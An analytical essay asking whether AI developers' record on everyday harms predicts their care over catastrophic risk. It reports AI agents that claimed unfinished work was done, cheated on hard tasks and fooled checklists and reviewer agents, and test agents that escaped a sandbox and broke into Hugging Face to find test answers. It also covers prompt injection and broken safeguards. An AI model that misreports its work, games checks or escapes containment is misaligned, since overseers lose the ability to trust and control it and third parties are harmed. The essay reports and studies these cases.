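Developers can't guarantee that a model will ignore hidden instructions, but they do choose whether to release it and what it can do after reading them. An assistant that can only summarise a web page will, at worst, produce a bad summary. If it can also send email or spend money, the same trick may do the user serious harm. David C recommends that a model have no more power while processing someone's text than that person has. The Record reports that the originator of this idea accepted that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". So developers can make the flaw much less dangerous, but doing so makes the product less useful.

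Paying less than that price isn't necessarily reckless. Email exposes people to fraud every day, and hardly anyone would ban it. But users should know what risk they are accepting, and David C finds that even experienced web developers misunderstand it. He also warns buyers about any supplier that claims to "stop" prompt injection. Buyers who believe such claims have no reason to pay extra for a safer design, so the market may do little until there are serious losses. He says a language model may be the wrong tool for organisations that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

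SQL injection is another reason not to read too much into how long a flaw lasts, because a flaw can persist for years even when programmers are able to fix it. Security researchers described SQL injection attacks in the 1990s, but the attacks peaked only around 2010, and it took a decade of breaches to make safer defaults common.

### Safeguards that weaken in long conversations

In August 2025, OpenAI admitted that ChatGPT's safeguards could weaken over a long conversation. It said ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but "after many messages over a long period of time" give an answer that its training should have prevented. The admission bears directly on the Raine case, in which the conversations lasted for months.

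OpenAI's own later tests show progress. In October 2025 it estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in long conversations chosen because they were likely to go wrong. It has since begun giving ChatGPT short summaries of safety-relevant context. OpenAI reports that with GPT-5.5 Instant, these summaries improved safe responses by 39% in cases involving suicide and self-harm, and by 52% in cases involving harm to others. These percentages don't show how many bad answers remain, because an improvement of 39% could mean a rise from 50% safe to about 70%, or from 70% to about 97%.

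OpenAI calls recognising a danger that emerges only over time "a difficult, long-term challenge", and it probably is. A message that looks harmless alone may be alarming after twenty others, and a system that remembers too much may keep treating someone as at risk because of one bad evening. But the summaries didn't make ordinary conversations noticeably worse. Users in OpenAI's tests had no meaningful preference between answers with and without them, so fear of annoying customers is a poor reason for not having tried something similar sooner.

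OpenAI could have reduced the danger without a perfect remedy by limiting the length of conversations, as Character.AI did for teenagers shortly before its ban. That would have frustrated many people who were in no danger, including those using ChatGPT for long pieces of work, but OpenAI could have applied the limit only to conversations that had mentioned suicide. Even a well-intentioned developer will miss this failure if it tests mainly short exchanges. OpenAI has described new tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health.

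### Agents that overstate their work

Businesses buy AI agents to get work done, so an agent that skips part of a task and reports success is bad for its developer as well as its user. In April 2026, Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, published *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, which describes repeated cases of this. The post draws mainly on one researcher's work with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6.

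In one case, the researcher asked an agent to set up some new computers. The setup script produced errors, but the agent said it had finished. In another, the researcher asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a different way of running tasks. The agent wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because nothing they checked had changed, and the agent said the leftover code was deliberate, to keep the program compatible. When the researcher asked directly whether it had made the conversion, it said no.

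Such direct questions usually got honest answers. But on some very hard tasks with no automatic check, Opus 4.6 cheated well over half the time. The researcher tried checklists, but the agents often evaded them. The researcher then had other agents review the work, but the first agents' reports sometimes fooled the reviewers. Measures designed for the specific faults solved about 80% of one problem and about 50% of another, but slowed the work.

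Redwood Research suspects that the main cause is poor grading during training. Suppose an agent that admits it did half the task gets half a mark, while an agent that hides the gap gets a full mark if the grader misses it and nothing if the grader catches it. Hiding the gap scores higher on average whenever the grader misses more than half of such gaps. A grader is unlikely to miss that many when a program can test the result automatically, but quite likely to when the work is a research plan. The incentive is much like the one that encourages hallucination, and it fits Soares's account of developers who ask for one thing and get something slightly different.

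The post gives about a 70% chance that this behaviour will be greatly reduced within a year, and about a 45% chance that it will nearly disappear. The researcher expects similar behaviour to persist where even experts disagree about what good work looks like, because commercial pressure is most effective at removing faults that customers can see. The low cheating rates of Anthropic's newest models on Gray Swan's tracker, which covers ordinary work, are consistent with that forecast. The researcher's tasks were unusually long and difficult, so most customers would probably have seen fewer problems.

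Of the four cases, this one best supports the objection, but inability may not fully explain it. Redwood Research wants companies to shift some effort from making models more capable to making them less sloppy, which makes sense only if that effort would help. It also treats the behaviour as evidence of how carelessly companies may work when they are in a hurry. It says Anthropic's published descriptions of the two models would have led readers to expect much better conduct, and that commercial incentives might partly explain the mismatch.

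### Bias, where people disagree about the fix

A developer may be both willing and able to change a model's behaviour and still not know what change to make. Suppose a bank uses an AI model to approve loans for two groups of 100 applicants. In group A, 50 people would repay, and in group B, 20 would. The model finds 80% of the good borrowers in each group, and 80% of the people it approves in each group repay:

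| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 50 | 20 |
| Approved and would repay | 40 | 16 |
| Approved but would not repay | 10 | 4 |
| Share of people who would not repay but get a loan | 20% | 5% |

By two reasonable standards, the model treats the groups equally. But a person who would not repay is four times as likely to get a loan in group A. The bank can equalise that figure only by failing one of the other two standards. More money or better engineers can reduce mistakes, but as long as the groups differ and the model makes some mistakes, it can't meet all three standards.

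Chatbots and image generators raise similar disputes, though these are harder to express mathematically. In February 2024 Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating pictures of people after it produced images of racially diverse German soldiers from the Second World War. Google had tried to correct the tendency of image generators to show mostly white people, but applied the correction where it made no sense. Almost everyone agreed that the soldiers were a mistake, but people agree much less about whether a picture of "a doctor" should reflect the profession as it is or as they would like it to be.

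Disagreement is therefore a third explanation for an unresolved harm, besides inability and unwillingness, but it can also be an excuse. Nobody defends a medical chatbot that misses heart attacks more often in women than in men, so a developer that leaves this fault unfixed can't blame a clash of values. Even where people do disagree about the right answer, a developer can measure how its model treats different groups, publish the results and explain which standard it chose. Disagreement doesn't explain a failure to do any of these things.

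### How much of the objection survives?

All the leading developers have these failures, but to different degrees. Two companies' models have hallucination rates of 4% and about 57% on the same questions, and a limit they share can't explain most of that gap. It is also unclear whether every fix would pay, because customers often like a confident answer and an agent with fewer powers is harder to sell. Some of these failures therefore persist for much the same commercial reasons as flattery.

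The objection holds best for two narrower problems, which are getting a model to separate instructions from data reliably and grading work that even experts struggle to judge. Developers would profit from solving either, but more spending might not produce a solution soon. Their persistence is therefore very weak evidence of a developer's priorities. Those priorities show much more clearly in the powers a developer gives a model it knows attackers can trick, and in what it tells that model's buyers.

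## Does care over small harms predict care over large ones?

Meta's managers turned down parental controls that their staff wanted, and OpenAI went back to a version of ChatGPT that its chief executive had called too flattering. Even if both decisions show that the companies ranked something else above their users' safety, it doesn't follow that either would be careless with a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, since a company might neglect teenagers and still take the risk of mass death very seriously.

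The argument from everyday harm therefore needs a reason to think that developers who take care over small harms also take care over large ones. Safety researchers in mining, oil and chemicals have looked for such a link for almost a century, with mixed results.

### How much should one harm change our minds?

Evidence supports a suspicion only if we would be more likely to see that evidence when the suspicion is true than when it is false. The likelihood ratio measures this. It is the probability of the evidence if the suspicion is true, divided by its probability if the suspicion is false. To update a belief, we express it as odds and multiply by the ratio:

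new odds of carelessness = old odds × P(evidence if careless) / P(evidence if careful)

Suppose we start with even odds that a developer is careless about catastrophe. The percentages below are invented for illustration, and nobody has measured the real ones.

| Evidence | Share of careless developers that have it | Share of careful developers that have it | Likelihood ratio | Probability of carelessness if we find it | Probability if we know it is absent |
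|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An unfixed everyday harm | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 60% | 20% |
| A documented refusal of a known fix | 50% | 10% | 5 | 83% | 36% |

Nearly every careless developer has an unfixed harm, but so do most careful ones, because they also face hard problems. Finding an unfixed harm therefore raises the probability that a developer is careless only from 50% to 60%. Fewer careless developers leave a record of refusing a known fix, but very few careful ones do, so such a record is much stronger evidence of carelessness.

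The conclusion also depends on the initial estimate. Someone who initially thought there was only a 10% chance that the developer was careless would raise that to 36% after seeing the refusal, and could still reasonably think the developer was probably careful.

The most disputable number is the 10% of careful developers that refuse a known fix. Some careful developers may turn down everyday fixes as a form of triage, putting their limited safety effort into the gravest risks first. If triage raised the 10% to 30%, a refusal would lift the probability of carelessness to only about 63%, hardly more than an unfixed harm does. Triage is a plausible excuse when a fix needs the same scarce researchers as work on biological weapons risks, but a poor one for refusing parental controls, which ordinary product engineers can build.

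A company's unfixed harms add less evidence when they share a cause. Three independent ones would multiply the odds by 1.5 three times, for a probability of 77%. But ChatGPT's flattery, its encouragement of delusions and some users' dependence on it may all result from training that rewarded what users liked. Once we know about that training, the second and third harms add little evidence about OpenAI's priorities. If the three harms had no other cause, they would count as one and the probability would stay at 60%.

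The same caution applies to lawsuits. The 33 cases against OpenAI in San Francisco may show a lot about the scale of the damage, but they are not 33 separate pieces of evidence about how the company makes decisions. Failures in different products, under different managers and in different years would be much stronger evidence of that.

### Heinrich's triangle

In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurer, published the best-known claim about small and large accidents. According to the Open University's *Assessing risk in engineering, work and life*, he studied about 1,500 organisations and reported that for each major injury there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents that hurt nobody. Safety managers usually draw this as a triangle with the major injury at the top. Nobody can check the figures, because his original data are not available.

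The triangle has come to stand for two ideas. One is that small accidents greatly outnumber large ones, which is true in most workplaces but doesn't help predict disasters. The other is that minor and major accidents have the same causes, so a company can prevent major ones by dealing with minor ones. The argument about AI developers depends on something like this common-cause hypothesis. The hypothesis is far from obvious, since a factory could halve its minor injuries by laying non-slip floors without reducing its risk of an explosion.

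Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich’s Safety Triangle*, found some support for a link. They followed 27,446 American mines between 2000 and 2012 and tested whether incidents in one year predicted a death at the same mine in the next. Each additional permanently disabling injury multiplied the odds of a death the following year by 6.6. Each injury that caused lost working days multiplied them by 1.10, and each reportable incident that injured nobody by 1.08.

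But a large mine has more accidents of every kind because more people work there. When Yorio and Moore allowed for hours worked and for the other types of incident, the figure for disabling injuries fell from 6.6 to 1.37. The figure for incidents without injury fell to 1.02, and less serious injuries no longer predicted deaths. A follow-up, *Heinrich Revisited* (2020), also found that lesser incidents can predict deaths at a mine in a later year, though with significant caveats.

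Mines must report events such as roof falls, gas ignitions and fires that burn for more than 30 minutes, even if nobody is hurt. Per hour worked, mines that went on to have a death had reported nearly seven times as many of these events in the previous year as other mines, but had only about twice as many injuries that led to lost workdays. Part of the gap may arise because the comparison doesn't separate coal mines from gravel pits, which have fewer roof falls and fewer deaths. Still, a roof fall that injures nobody is plausibly a better warning of a death than a sprained ankle is, because the next roof fall could kill someone.

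Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2020), however, found no association between monthly injury rates and deaths over 15 years at ten companies, mostly in construction and energy. They concluded in *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* that injuries and deaths happen for different reasons.

That conclusion goes further than their evidence. They also found that 96% to 98% of the variation in injury rates was random, and a measure that noisy could hide a real link. In one example, a company has a single injury in 200,000 hours of work, about what 100 employees do in a year. Its true rate could be anywhere from 0.18 to 5.66 injuries per 200,000 hours. The study is therefore a better argument against judging companies by their injury rates than against the idea that small and large harms have common causes. Noise is less of a problem for AI developers, who can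 count failures over millions of conversations, but they have more trouble knowing which of those failures resemble a catastrophe.

In *Conditions of occurrence of major and minor accidents*, Hale considers the common-cause belief only partly true and warns that it can mislead people who apply it where it doesn't hold. That also seems the fairest reading of the studies above.

### BP's Texas City refinery

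On 23 March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. The US Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates such accidents, urged BP to set up an independent panel. BP set up and paid for the panel, which was chaired by James Baker, a former US Secretary of State. The panel visited BP's five American refineries, interviewed managers and workers, surveyed the workforce and had technical consultants review the plants. It did not investigate the cause of the explosion.

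The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) distinguished personal safety from process safety. Personal safety concerns accidents such as slips, falls and car crashes, which usually hurt one worker at a time. Process safety means controlling dangerous materials and energy by preventing leaks, corrosion, excessive pressure and failed alarms.

BP had greatly improved personal safety, and it took its falling injury rates as a sign that process safety was acceptable too. The panel said this gave BP "a false sense of confidence". At all five refineries, the panel found tolerance of serious departures from safe practice and apparent complacency about serious process risks.

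Investigators found it hard to tell whether BP had neglected safety or deliberately chosen to save money, and the same difficulty arises with AI developers. The panel did not have enough information to say whether BP had ever intentionally withheld resources from safety. According to CBS News, the Chemical Safety Board was harsher, finding that cost-cutting by BP and the refinery's previous owner had left the plant vulnerable to a catastrophe. In EHS Today's *CSB*, the board's chair, Carolyn Merritt, is reported as saying that BP's executives challenged their refineries in 2004 to cut another 25% from their budgets.

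The board also criticised the US workplace safety regulator for concentrating its inspections on sites with high injury rates and so paying less attention to rare disasters. Outsiders who judge AI developers by everyday harms could make the same mistake. If reputations depended on flattery scores and counts of fake nudes, a developer could improve those figures without strengthening its defences against catastrophe. It might even move staff from preventing catastrophes to reducing everyday harms.

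But BP is weaker evidence against the critics of AI developers than it first appears. It shows that a company can have a good record on small harms and still be careless about large ones, whereas the critics argue from developers' bad record on small harms. There were also warnings at Texas City before the disaster. Two other fatal incidents had occurred there in 2004, and BP's management system did not ensure that its refineries met its standards for equipment inspections and critical alarms on time. Anyone who had looked at those failures instead of the number of minor injuries would have had good reason to worry.

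### A test at more than a thousand chemical plants

One refinery is too little evidence to answer the question, especially one that is well known because it exploded. In *Linking OII and RMP data*, Elliott, Kleindorfer and colleagues (2008) studied American facilities that stored large amounts of toxic or flammable chemicals. Most of these facilities had no major accident. Isadore Rosenthal, one of the five authors, also served on the Baker panel.

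Researchers combined a government database of workers' ordinary injuries and illnesses with another of serious chemical accidents, both for 1996 to 2000, and could match 1,086 facilities. The average facility had 3.4 injuries or illnesses a year for every 100 full-time workers. Ninety-five facilities had a chemical accident that injured someone, and 53 had one that killed someone, forced people to evacuate or shelter, damaged the environment or destroyed at least $100,000 of property.

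The 53 facilities with the most damaging accidents had 24% fewer ordinary injuries than the rest. This is because different industries have different dangers, not because everyday safety makes disasters more likely. Poultry processors have many injuries but relatively few hazardous chemicals, while petrochemical plants have fewer injuries and far more material that can explode.

Elliott and colleagues therefore compared facilities with similar levels of hazard, using a score based on the number of dangerous chemicals at each site and how far the stock of each exceeded its reporting threshold. After this adjustment, they found no statistically significant link between ordinary injuries and either kind of chemical accident. Facilities with more than 10 injuries per 100 workers a year appeared more likely to have a chemical accident that injured someone, but this could easily have been chance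 (p = 0.14). Separate analyses of food processors and chemical manufacturers gave similarly weak results.

There were so few major accidents that the study could have missed a modest link. But it tested fairly directly whether everyday safety predicts catastrophe, and the authors found "only weak evidence" that it does.

They suggest that a company that responds only to costs might prevent ordinary injuries but neglect the risk of a rare explosion. Preventing injuries soon saves money on workers' compensation, while the savings from preventing an explosion are distant and hard to see. AI developers could have the same incentives once lawsuits make flattery expensive. If a developer made its chatbot less flattering because of legal pressure, that would show that it responds to such pressure, which may not help with a disaster that no court could compensate.

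Elliott and colleagues also distinguish two versions of the hypothesis. In the first, everyday safety is sufficient, so a low injury rate would mean a low risk of disaster. They found no support for this. In the second, everyday safety is necessary but not sufficient, so a high injury rate would be a warning, but the risk of disaster could still be high where injuries are rare. They found limited support for this version, which is closer to Adler's argument. He says developers must show that they can manage today's risks before anyone trusts them with greater ones, but he doesn't claim that this is enough.

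A bad record can be strong evidence of carelessness while a good one is only weak evidence of care, but only if bad records are rare. Suppose 10% of careless companies and 2% of careful ones have a bad record. If we start out thinking a company is 50% likely to be careless, finding a bad record raises that probability to 83%, while finding none lowers it only to 48%. A harm that most developers' products cause, such as some degree of flattery, can't provide such strong evidence. Critics who want to use everyday conduct as a warning therefore need to point to unusual failures, such as Grok's millions of sexualised images, rather than faults that every chatbot shares.

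### What does aviation add?

All these studies count accidents, whereas Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares look at what people do after something goes wrong. In *We Know What It Looks Like When a Problem Is Being Treated*, another part of the online supplement to their book, they compare AI developers with American aviation, which handles more than 44,000 flights a day and has had about one fatal accident a year over the last two decades.

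Investigators' reports on aircraft accidents contain nearly 200 pages of data and analysis. Yudkowsky and Soares quote one about a fan blade that broke off an engine because of metal fatigue. The investigators compared it with a blade that broke in a 2016 accident, six other cracked blades from that 2016 engine, and 15 more cracked blades found in engines of the same type. They recorded how much each blade had been used before anyone found the crack. Most of these blades were still in one piece, but each had the kind of fault that could bring down an aircraft.

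Yudkowsky and Soares argue that serious engineers treat every oddity as important because disasters often come from several minor malfunctions at once. They say AI developers see more and more warning signs and carry on.

How a developer responds to a small harm is a better test than the number of harms, because a well-run industry can have many small faults. It is also harder to pass by improving a single headline figure, which was how BP misled itself. A developer that learns its chatbot flatters people can suppress the flattery, or it can work out why training produced the flattery and look for the same fault elsewhere.

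Flattery is a promising case for this approach because it may share a technical cause with something much worse. OpenAI's rewards missed what its developers intended, and a far more capable model trained with that kind of flaw might deceive its developers in more dangerous ways. Investigating flattery could therefore be direct work on catastrophic risk. Grok's fake nudes are less likely to share a technical cause with a catastrophe, since the main remedy was a stricter filter. They matter for catastrophic risk mainly if the same executives and rushed launches also determine how carefully xAI tests for dangerous abilities.

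Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that no developer is "even mildly cautious or rigorous" about safety is too sweeping. Within about a week of launching an update that made its model flatter users, OpenAI published an explanation of how its reward signals had combined to cause the flattery, and changed its rules for launches. This response did some of what an aviation accident report does, though OpenAI left out technical details that outsiders would need to check its explanation.

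The comparison is also partly unfair to AI developers. Airlines don't write the official reports on their own crashes. Separate institutions do, and aviation had decades to build them. The lack of similar institutions for chatbots is partly a failure of governments. Yudkowsky and Soares also offer no data on whether companies that investigate small faults have fewer disasters. Their evidence is one very safe industry, which may even be too cautious. They note that relaxing some aviation rules might save lives, because cheaper flights would draw people off the roads.

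Some of their other examples concern how much danger people knowingly accept. NASA allows at most a 1-in-270 chance that a rocket launch will kill its crew. Amodei has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at between 10% and 25%. This contrast has nothing to do with everyday harms, since a developer could handle every complaint about its chatbot perfectly while accepting odds like Amodei's.

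### Do the developers' own grades match?

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) provides a rough test on AI developers themselves. It comes from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the Summer 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies in six domains, using evidence collected up to 3 June. Two of the domains roughly correspond to care over small harms and care over large ones. Current Harms covers how a company's products behave now, and Safety Frameworks covers its published policies for managing the risks of its most advanced models.

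| Company | Current Harms | Rank | Safety Frameworks | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | 1 | B- | 1 |
| OpenAI | C | 2.5 | C+ | 2 |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.5 | C | 3 |
| Z.ai | C- | 4.5 | D- | 6.5 |
| Alibaba Cloud | C- | 4.5 | D- | 6.5 |
| Meta | D- | 6.5 | C- | 4 |
| DeepSeek | D- | 6.5 | F | 8.5 |
| xAI | F | 8.5 | D | 5 |
| Mistral | F | 8.5 | F | 8.5 |

Companies with the same grade share the average of their ranks. The rank correlation between the two domains is 0.74, where 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order. So companies with better grades for current harms also tend to have better grades for their frameworks, as the argument from everyday harm predicts.

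But nine companies are a very small sample, and by a standard approximation the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9. The result also depends almost entirely on Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which lead in both domains. Among the other six companies the correlation is only 0.06, so a company's grade for current harms is practically no help in predicting its grade for frameworks.

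#### The exceptions

Meta is the clearest exception. It came fourth for its framework, and reviewers praised its analysis of how people might cause severe harm with its models. Its D- for current harms partly reflects child safety problems that, in one reviewer's words, led to "a $375 million jury finding". Meta may take catastrophic risk more seriously than harm to teenagers, or it may be good at writing policies. The grades can't distinguish these explanations, because the framework domain mostly assesses what a company has published.

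xAI failed on current harms, where reviewers cited the images Grok had made of women and children, but got a D for its framework. The difference is less impressive than it looks. Reviewers found some useful analysis in the framework, but considered its danger thresholds "effectively non-binding" because nobody had clear authority to act on them. xAI's place above Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud mainly reflects the fact that it has published a framework and they haven't.

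Those two Chinese companies have the opposite pattern, with reasonable grades for current harms and poor ones for frameworks. Alibaba's models did better than reviewers expected on standard safety tests. The Future of Life Institute says both companies' ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation rather than their own leadership on safety. If so, their conduct shows how they respond to government demands but gives little evidence of how they would handle a danger that no rule covers.

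#### What the grades leave out

The same panel graded both domains, although not every reviewer graded every domain. A reviewer who thinks well of Anthropic or badly of xAI may let that opinion affect the company's grades in both. This could produce a correlation even if the two kinds of care were unrelated. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't check for this by comparing one reviewer's grades for current harms with another's for frameworks.

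Current Harms is also an imperfect measure of everyday harm. Four of its nine indicators are sets of standard safety tests. The others cover watermarks, users' privacy, whether safeguards survive when someone retrains a model, the company's record on serious incidents, and military use. One reviewer called the domain "not a fully representative assessment of current harm". The institute accepts that the domain probably understates harm, because psychosis, self-harm and wrongful deaths are hard to compare across companies. Some of the standard tests measure whether a model resists misuse, which matters for catastrophic risk too, so part of the correlation may come from measuring the same thing twice.

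The test also needs a record of catastrophes. Elliott and colleagues could count explosions, but no AI company has yet had the kind of disaster that its framework is meant to prevent. A good framework grade is a forecast by experts who read the company's documents. It is even weaker evidence where companies have softened their promises, as several did with their pledges to pause development.

The index's third relevant domain, Existential Safety, covers strategies and research for controlling AI that could match or exceed human abilities. It is a closer match for catastrophic risk, but six of the nine companies got an F, so its grades only repeat the division between the top three and everyone else.

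### Would a careful developer be able to prevent a catastrophe?

Even if care over small harms did predict care over large ones, it would not predict success in preventing the large ones. Anthropic has the best grades for current harms and for its framework, but only a D+ for Existential Safety. One reviewer judged its plan for reducing the danger "sensible but entirely inadequate".

Everyday harms show the most about a developer's priorities when the developer could easily have fixed them, so these harms are a poor guide to whether anyone can fix the larger problem. xAI could have stopped Grok's fake nudes by removing a feature, but a developer whose model had learned to hide its intentions might not know that anything needed fixing. Yudkowsky and Soares think that nobody, however careful, could use today's methods to safely build AI far more capable than humans.

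Most of the encouraging evidence about developers consists of repairs they made after the public had found the harm, such as OpenAI's withdrawal of its flattering update and xAI's first block on Grok's images. Those repairs came too late for some people, but the companies survived to make them and could learn from their mistakes. A lasting loss of human control would by definition leave no such opportunity, so a developer's speed at fixing mistakes is weak evidence of whether it would prevent one it couldn't fix.

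## How have these developers handled catastrophic risk so far?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the internet and attacked another company's computers. The damage fell far short of a catastrophe, but OpenAI had lost control of capable models, which is one of the dangers safety frameworks are meant to prevent. Developers have also paid for defences against biological weapons, held back some models and weakened some of their promises. Outsiders can therefore compare the critics' forecast about catastrophic risk with what developers have done.

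### Carry-over or triage?

Critics predict that a company that puts growth ahead of its users' safety will also put growth ahead of everyone else's safety. The competing prediction is that a developer leaves lesser harms for later because its best people are working on the gravest ones, so a developer with a poor record on flattery may even have a good one on biological weapons.

The forecasts differ most about what a developer will do when protecting against catastrophe means losing revenue or its lead over rivals. A developer that practises triage should keep the protection anyway, and should watch its most dangerous models very closely. If neglect of everyday harms extends to catastrophic risks, the protection will be strong only while it threatens neither, and the company will miss or overrule warnings, as OpenAI did before it launched the update that made its model flatter users.

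Triage also means leaving lesser harms unaddressed in order to deal with graver ones, so a developer that handles both well, or neglects both, isn't practising it. Anthropic is therefore a poor example, because it has the best grades in the AI Safety Index for current harms and for its safety framework. xAI is a poor example too. The Future of Life Institute found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team or was working on existential safety at all, so the company can't plausibly say that graver dangers kept it too busy to fix Grok's images.

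Meta comes closest to the pattern. Its managers turned down parental controls, but it has published a fairly detailed framework for severe risks and pays outsiders who report flaws that could contribute to a catastrophe. Even so, nothing in the published record suggests that Meta refused the controls because it needed the engineers for something more important.

### Filters against biological weapons

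Safety frameworks cover only severe harms. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which applies the company's framework to its models, runs to 186 pages. An online guide, *making sense of the misalignment risk model*, lists the three threats the report covers: models that act against their developer's wishes when the stakes are high, AI that automates AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. The report does not cover flattery or false statements. Developers clearly sort harms by severity, but writing a document costs them little, and their spending on the gravest harms is better evidence of triage.

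Since mid-2025 Anthropic has run a classifier, a separate program that checks Claude's answers and blocks any that would help someone make a biological weapon. No law requires the classifier, which the company added after tests suggested that AI models might double or triple a person's chance of success in several relevant areas. Amodei says that these classifiers make up close to 5% of the total cost of running some models for customers.

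Amodei credits some other developers with similar filters, but worries that those developers will remove them. He calls this a prisoner's dilemma because each company saves money by dropping its filter, whatever the others do, but everyone is worse off if they all drop it.

The UK's AI Security Institute has found signs of the same priority across the industry. In December 2025, it reported that its testers had eventually broken the safeguards of every system they tried. Breaking the safeguards against biological misuse took about 10 minutes of expert work with one model, but more than seven hours with another released six months later. Safeguards against many other kinds of harmful request were weaker.

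These results fit triage, because developers have put their strongest protections on the risks that could kill the most people. But refusing to help with a pathogen loses a developer very few customers beyond some biologists who find the refusals frustrating, whereas OpenAI's less flattering model annoyed people who used ChatGPT every day. A developer may therefore be willing to spend 5% of its running costs on a filter but not to give up something its customers want.

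The filters also make triage a weaker excuse for leaving some everyday harms unresolved. Running one more filter mostly takes computing power and ordinary engineering, so a company that can filter for biological weapons can probably filter for fake nudes too, without taking its best researchers off other work.

### Models that developers held back

Withholding a finished model is a bigger sacrifice, because the developer has already paid for the training. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, a model that had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. According to the Future of Life Institute, Mythos could write working attacks without human guidance, in some cases for less than $50. In June Anthropic released Fable 5, a successor with more safeguards. Within days the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend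 it, citing national security.

Amodei counts delaying Mythos among Anthropic's costly decisions in favour of safety. He listed these decisions in October 2026 in reply to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who had listed decisions that pointed the other way. Mowshowitz (2026) reprints the exchange in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. He accepts that the decisions on Amodei's list were expensive, but thinks that in several cases Anthropic had to make them anyway for other legitimate reasons. With Mythos, for example, a company that released a cheap tool for breaking into every major browser could expect trouble from governments and from its own business customers. Because Anthropic also had self-interested reasons to delay, the delay is weaker evidence of its priorities than it first appears.

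Holding a model back also protects the public from only some dangers. Criminals can't buy access to an unreleased model, but the developer's staff still use and test it. The models that attacked Hugging Face in July were unreleased.

### Weaker promises to pause

The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or cancelled pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached a danger threshold. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. The institute's reviewers said this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

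Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic risk, and that several reviewers share its worries. That might lead them to grade harshly, but it hardly affects the finding, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of a pledge. Amodei doesn't deny that Anthropic changed its policy, and he defends the change as necessary for flexibility.

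Anthropic and OpenAI have since said they support having the option to slow or pause development, and the head of Google DeepMind has said he would support a pause. But each wants other well-resourced developers in the United States and China to stop at the same time and on the same verifiable terms, and none has offered to go first. According to the institute, the proposals also don't define what would start a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

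The retreat from these pledges is good evidence for carry-over. When the pledges were new, developers were far from the thresholds, so promising to stop at them required no sacrifice. Four developers softened the promise as their models became more capable and a pause became a real possibility. OpenAI made a similar choice on a smaller scale in 2025, when it kept a flattering version of ChatGPT because the alternative was less capable.

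However, there is a respectable argument for the new conditions. Suppose a developer's next model has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a rival will soon build one that is just as dangerous. If the developer pauses and the rival carries on, the risk stays close to 1% and the developer loses its lead. If there is a 40% chance that the rival would pause in response, pausing reduces the risk by about 0.4 percentage points, which may be well worth losing the lead. A developer that takes catastrophe seriously could therefore refuse to pause alone if it honestly believes that nobody would follow. But if every developer uses this argument, none of them will pause.

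### OpenAI's test agents attack Hugging Face

OpenAI was running the agents in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep them off the internet. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, reports that the agents used an unknown flaw to escape, then moved through OpenAI's internal systems to a computer with internet access. According to OpenAI, the agents reasoned that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, might store the answers to the test they were taking. They broke into its systems, partly with stolen credentials.

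The agents were cheating on a test, much like the models in Kouremetis's exercises that searched the web for a published solution. This habit is merely annoying in an agent that writes software, but dangerous in one that can break into other companies' systems. It links small and large harms more directly than anything about a company's character does.

OpenAI did not notice the attack until well after the threat was over and the FBI knew about it, according to a Reuters report cited in Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). In August the company said it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems.

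California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* puts the length of the attack at about two and a half days and the number of agents in the hundreds. The state alleges that:

- OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, without proper oversight.
- In the preceding weeks it ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped.
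- The attack was "the predictable result of an internal culture" that put growth and speed before safety.
- OpenAI admitted to the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.
- It obstructed the state's investigation by supplying mostly public material and redacted messages.

No court has tested any of this yet. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) reports that OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the state.

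The figure of 80 is hard to interpret without knowing how many tests OpenAI ran and what it counted as a loss of control. Some of the cases may have been trivial, and a company that searches its records thoroughly will find more cases. But the complaint describes some serious ones, including an attack in which agents gained administrator access to critical OpenAI systems.

California also complains that OpenAI removed safeguards from the models it was testing. This is normal practice, because testers can't measure how dangerous a model is if it refuses to attack anything. But removing the safeguards makes the sandbox and the monitoring much more important, since little else keeps the model from reaching the internet.

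In August, fifteen states had already written of OpenAI's "inability or unwillingness" to keep its products safe, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). Both words probably apply, but to different parts of the failure. Nobody knows how to train a capable agent that never cheats, and even a careful engineer can miss an unknown flaw in a sandbox. It is much harder to blame the limits of science when a developer fails to notice for days that hundreds of its own agents are attacking another company.

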